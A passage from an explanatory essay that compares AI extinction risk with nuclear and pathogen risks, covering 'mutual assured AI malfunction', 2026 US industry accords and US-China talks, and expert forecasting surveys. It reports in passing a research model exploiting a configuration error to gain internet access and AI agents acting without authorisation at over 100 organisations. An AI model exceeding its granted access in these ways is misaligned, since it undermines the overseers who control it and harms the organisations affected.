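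Makrehchi argues that history is reassuring because people eventually found ways to govern every earlier upheaval, including the arrival of nuclear weapons, though he still thinks AI carries a small chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. This history is some evidence that humans can adapt, but it is much weaker evidence about dangers that allow only one mistake, because no one would survive such a mistake to record it.

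### Mutual sabotage

Deterrence might restrain governments racing to build superintelligence, even if it could not restrain the superintelligence itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now the chief AI officer of Meta.

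"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state would sabotage a rival's project if the rival seemed about to dominate the world with a superintelligence or lose control of one. The state could begin by spying and secretly interfering with the system's training. It could then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and bomb them as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would gain much by racing.

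The three authors want such a brake because, as they warn in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. They compare this to the Cold War, when some people thought it better to risk nuclear war than to live under communism.

Mutual sabotage resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to destroy a country that has attacked it, and both sides would know that an attack had happened. Under mutual sabotage, a state would attack before anyone had been harmed, because it judged that a rival's training run had become too dangerous. A mistaken attack would do less harm at first, because it would target a project rather than a population, but states would have chances to make that mistake much more often.

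Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looked harmless. They cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote the 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of MIRI has suggested changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

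But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were plainly going through an intelligence explosion. This makes the threat of sabotage more believable and more frightening.

States have tried to sabotage nuclear projects, with mixed results. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and Iraq went on to pursue the bomb in secret. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. Unlike China and the United States, neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

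An AI project might recover even faster than the Iranian one did, because its owners can keep copies of the system elsewhere. They would also have a reason to scatter or bury their data centres, which would make any later inspections harder. Sabotage is a poor substitute for an agreement, but it could still be useful if a few months' delay gave governments time to reach one.

In an essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang himself wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Sabotage can determine who wins the race to build such a machine, or when, but it would not help anyone control it afterwards.

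### Controls at the end of 2026

AI companies have so far stopped their own work for short periods. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026. In September it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October. Both times, OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to restart. NDTV also reports that in July more than 1,000 people in the industry, including Amodei, asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown.

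The US government chose a voluntary arrangement, announcing an executive order and an accord with the industry on 29 September 2026. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

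The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials on 3 December. They agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

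This is more than the industry had a year earlier, and one of the planned controls deals directly with models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways. But the companies will choose and pay their auditors, while the IAEA's inspectors do not work for the plants they inspect. Companies also pay the auditors of their financial accounts, but the law specifies what those auditors must check and punishes fraud. The AI accord is voluntary, so a company that failed its audit could carry on.

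After a summit in Washington in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, Bessent said they also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which cites The Hindu.

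The incident channel has a nuclear precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the following year. An AI channel would need more than a direct line, according to Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Neither government could warn the other of an AI escape that a company had hidden or failed to notice.

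Bessent says Presidents Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen in November, agreeing that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. But VOA found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. Such an agreement would be very hard to verify, since an inspector cannot tell from a missile whether an officer made the decision or approved a machine's recommendation without thinking. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, fears that commanders under pressure will rely on the machine unless governments specify which decisions people must make.

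None of this yet resembles the treaties on nuclear weapons, but it may be unfair to expect it to so soon. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. The IAEA opened in 1957, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. Makrehchi thinks that treaties of that kind may be too slow for AI. Trump has ruled out the most obvious alternative for now, saying at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

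### What people can still stop

In some ways nuclear weapons are harder to control than any existing AI system. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and the nuclear powers keep roughly 2,000 warheads ready to fire at short notice. By contrast, OpenAI could stop its training runs in September, and outside experiments, no AI system is known to have prevented its developers from switching it off. Published models are an exception, because a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Even then, the model does nothing until somebody runs it.

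Nuclear deterrence also has to work for as long as the weapons exist. Rendall and colleagues call its failure in the long run a statistical near-certainty. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and over 500 years it would fall below 1 percent.

The conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying well above zero. If governments halved that risk every ten years, starting from 1 percent, the chance of avoiding nuclear war forever would be about 82 percent. Better locks and smaller arsenals could therefore make a permanent difference. RAND's findings also suggest that many people would survive even if deterrence failed.

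The same arithmetic would apply to a superintelligence that obeyed people only because they guarded it well. The guards would have to succeed every year, against a system that might be growing more capable. A system that shared its makers' goals would not need such guards, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that shared goals would be enough, because an aligned system might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

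For now, AI is easier to stop than a nuclear attack but harder to keep within its limits. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and no owner of nuclear weapons has ever had to send similar notices about its weapons. OpenAI could switch the agents off throughout, but this did not help the organisations until somebody noticed what the agents were doing.

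## How experts' estimates rank the risks

A threat that is hard to control may still be unlikely to kill everyone, so researchers have also asked people how likely each threat is. Few sets of estimates allow a fair comparison, because they would have to cover several threats and use the same definition and roughly the same period for all of them.

### Three comparisons

Participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford guessed the chance that various disasters would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. They called the survey informal and warned readers to treat the results with caution, partly because some people who left a question blank may have meant zero.

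In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These figures cover a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that Ord's figure for AI assumes people will make a serious effort to reduce the danger, and that his estimate would be higher without that effort.

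The largest comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, and could win money for persuasive arguments. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000.

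The institute handled the most extreme questions about pathogens separately, because it feared that discussing how to kill everyone with a disease might inspire someone to try. Participants answered these questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without writing down their reasons. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that only seven biology specialists completed the second survey.

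The table gives the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. Ord's figure is instead his estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120. The last column gives specialists' estimates for their own field.

| Threat | Oxford conference, 2008 | Ord, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Specialists, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 2% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
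| Nuclear weapons | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 19% | 17% | 1% | 6% |

AI comes first in every column, although the 2008 participants gave nanotechnology weapons the same estimate, 5 percent. The tournament had no question about nanotechnology, and none of the three comparisons gives a figure for ordinary robots.

The specialists think extinction by AI is about eight times as likely as the superforecasters do, but both groups rate it about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons. Ord's ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is 100 to 1. The estimates agree less about second place. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons well above engineered pathogens, while everyone else puts pathogens well above nuclear weapons.

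The columns are not independent. Ord and Bostrom worked at the same institute in Oxford, and many people in this field read the same books. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes its finding that about 42 percent of the experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The superforecasters also put AI first, and their agreement is therefore better evidence for the ranking than another survey of people who already work on existential risk would be.

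### How many catastrophes would end in extinction?

The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.38 percent chance of extinction by AI. The second figure is 18 percent of the first, so they seem to expect a little more than one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction.

| Threat | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Share ending in extinction | Catastrophe by 2100, specialists | Share ending in extinction |
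|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 18% | 12% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 1% | 3% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.2% | 0.85% | 1% |

The superforecasters think a nuclear catastrophe is nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they expect almost all nuclear catastrophes to leave survivors, so they rank AI above nuclear weapons as an extinction risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that participants may have ranked AI highest because it could hunt down survivors. Some participants disagreed, arguing that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them.

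The biology specialists expect a third of engineered-pathogen catastrophes to end in extinction, a larger share than the AI specialists expect for AI catastrophes. This counts against the view that an AI catastrophe is uniquely likely to kill everyone, and it fits RAND's finding that engineered pathogens were harder to rule out as a cause of extinction than nuclear weapons. But the biology estimate comes from seven people, and the superforecasters put the share at about 1 percent. When Williams pooled the experts from all fields, biological threats ranked below both AI and nuclear weapons.

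Williams also suggests that the biology specialists may have been thinking partly of an AI system that releases a pathogen on purpose. If so, some of the danger in the pathogen row also comes from AI. The questions group deaths by cause, but deaths from a virus released by a superintelligence would fit in both rows.

These shares are rough for other reasons too. The person with the middle answer on catastrophe may not have the middle answer on extinction, so dividing one median by the other may not match any one person's opinion. Each row also covers different specialists, and those in one field may simply be more pessimistic than those in another.

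The same division for the 2008 survey, using a billion deaths instead of the 10 percent threshold, gives 10 percent for nuclear war and 20 percent for engineered pandemics. It gives 100 percent for superintelligence because the median estimate was 5 percent for both a billion deaths and extinction. The tournament's participants thought humanity was much more likely to survive an AI catastrophe than these medians imply.

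### How the forecasts have fared

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its participants badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with results for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the AI specialists 8.6 percent. Across that question and three on tests of language models, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and the specialists 24.6 percent.

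An AI specialist who correctly predicts that AI will soon win mathematics medals can still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone. Across all 38 questions, which included energy technology and nuclear arsenals, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. The institute also found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been and how likely they thought extinction was.

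Faster progress should still raise the estimates of AI risk somewhat. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, while the specialists raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent. The groups were still far apart when they made the same assumption about AGI's arrival, so they disagree mainly about what AGI would do.

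Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had not materially changed either side's views, although participants could earn money by being persuasive. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. The two groups then looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. This seems more useful than averaging such different estimates.

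More recent panels have tended to study one threat at a time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain abilities. Such an epidemic could kill as few as about one person in 80,000, so the figure cannot replace the tournament's estimates for catastrophe or extinction.

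### Estimates for AI alone

Surveys of AI researchers have the same limitation. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which experts gave human-level AI an average 18 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. In another survey, from 2016, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group in 2023 and also found a median of 5 percent, for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They asked other researchers about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10 percent. It should have been lower than 5 percent, because the second question covers only some of the ways the outcome could happen.

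In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. That is more than 130 times the superforecasters' estimate of 0.074 percent for nuclear weapons, but their own estimate for AI is only five times their estimate for nuclear weapons. Most of the difference between these ratios comes from comparing a more worried person with less worried ones. Tournament participants who gave high estimates for one threat generally gave high estimates for the others, so a fair comparison also needs Hubinger's estimate for nuclear war.

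The estimates also cover different periods. Extending Hubinger's estimate to 2100 at a constant 10 percent per decade gives a risk from AI of about 54 percent, but the risk may not stay constant. McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, and step risks, which come with a single transition. Nuclear war is a state risk, because somebody might use nuclear weapons in any year that they exist. Superintelligence is closer to a step risk and fits a constant yearly rate badly, because most of the danger might come soon after somebody builds one.

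### What such numbers can show

Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, so over time they can check whether it rains on 30 percent of the days they give a 30 percent chance of rain. Nobody can check estimates of human extinction this way, because it has never happened and no one would be left to check them if it did. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments do not suit the subject because feedback is slow and there are no good substitutes for long-run outcomes.

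The institute tried to get round the problem by rewarding people for predicting what other participants would say. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Among the fifth of superforecasters who predicted best, the median for AI was 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for superforecasters as a whole. Better judges may therefore be less worried, but the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group whose members have discussed forecasts with one another a lot.

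Forecasters can use historical records to estimate the likelihood of some smaller disasters. Several teams calculated from past epidemics that a natural disease had a 20 to 24 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The superforecasters lowered this to about 4 percent and the biology specialists to about 8 percent, mainly because medicine has improved. The two groups disagreed much more about extinction by an engineered pathogen, for which there is no historical record. The specialists' median estimate was 100 times the superforecasters'.

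Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had thought about the subject before. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the difference between 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

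The participants seem to have struggled with small numbers too. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural disasters add up to about 0.5 percent for extinction, but their median for extinction from all causes was 1 percent. Medians need not add up exactly, and some people may have been thinking of threats that were not on the list. For catastrophes, though, the medians for the same four risks add up to 8 percent, much closer to the overall median of 9 percent. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that seven of 163 participants gave extinction by AI a probability of exactly zero, which, taken literally, means that no evidence could ever change their minds.

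The samples also have problems. Another reader of the institute's announcement notes that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, against 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who took part were unusually open to strange ideas. Peter McCluskey, who criticised Freitas's calculations about grey goo, took part as a superforecaster. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as saying he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

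RAND's researchers doubt that estimates like these help governments make policy, and they studied what an AI system would need to kill everyone instead of how likely that was. A government can learn from their approach what to guard. But a government with a limited budget also has to choose between guarding laboratories, securing warheads and testing AI systems, and any choice implies a judgement about which danger is greater. Writing that judgement down as an estimate at least lets other people see it and object.

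People can agree on some of these choices while disagreeing about the probabilities. The institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although they disagreed widely about how dangerous it was. When the institute asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these threats yet, the experts still put AI first. The superforecasters did too before the tournament, but afterwards they gave the most to reducing nuclear risk.
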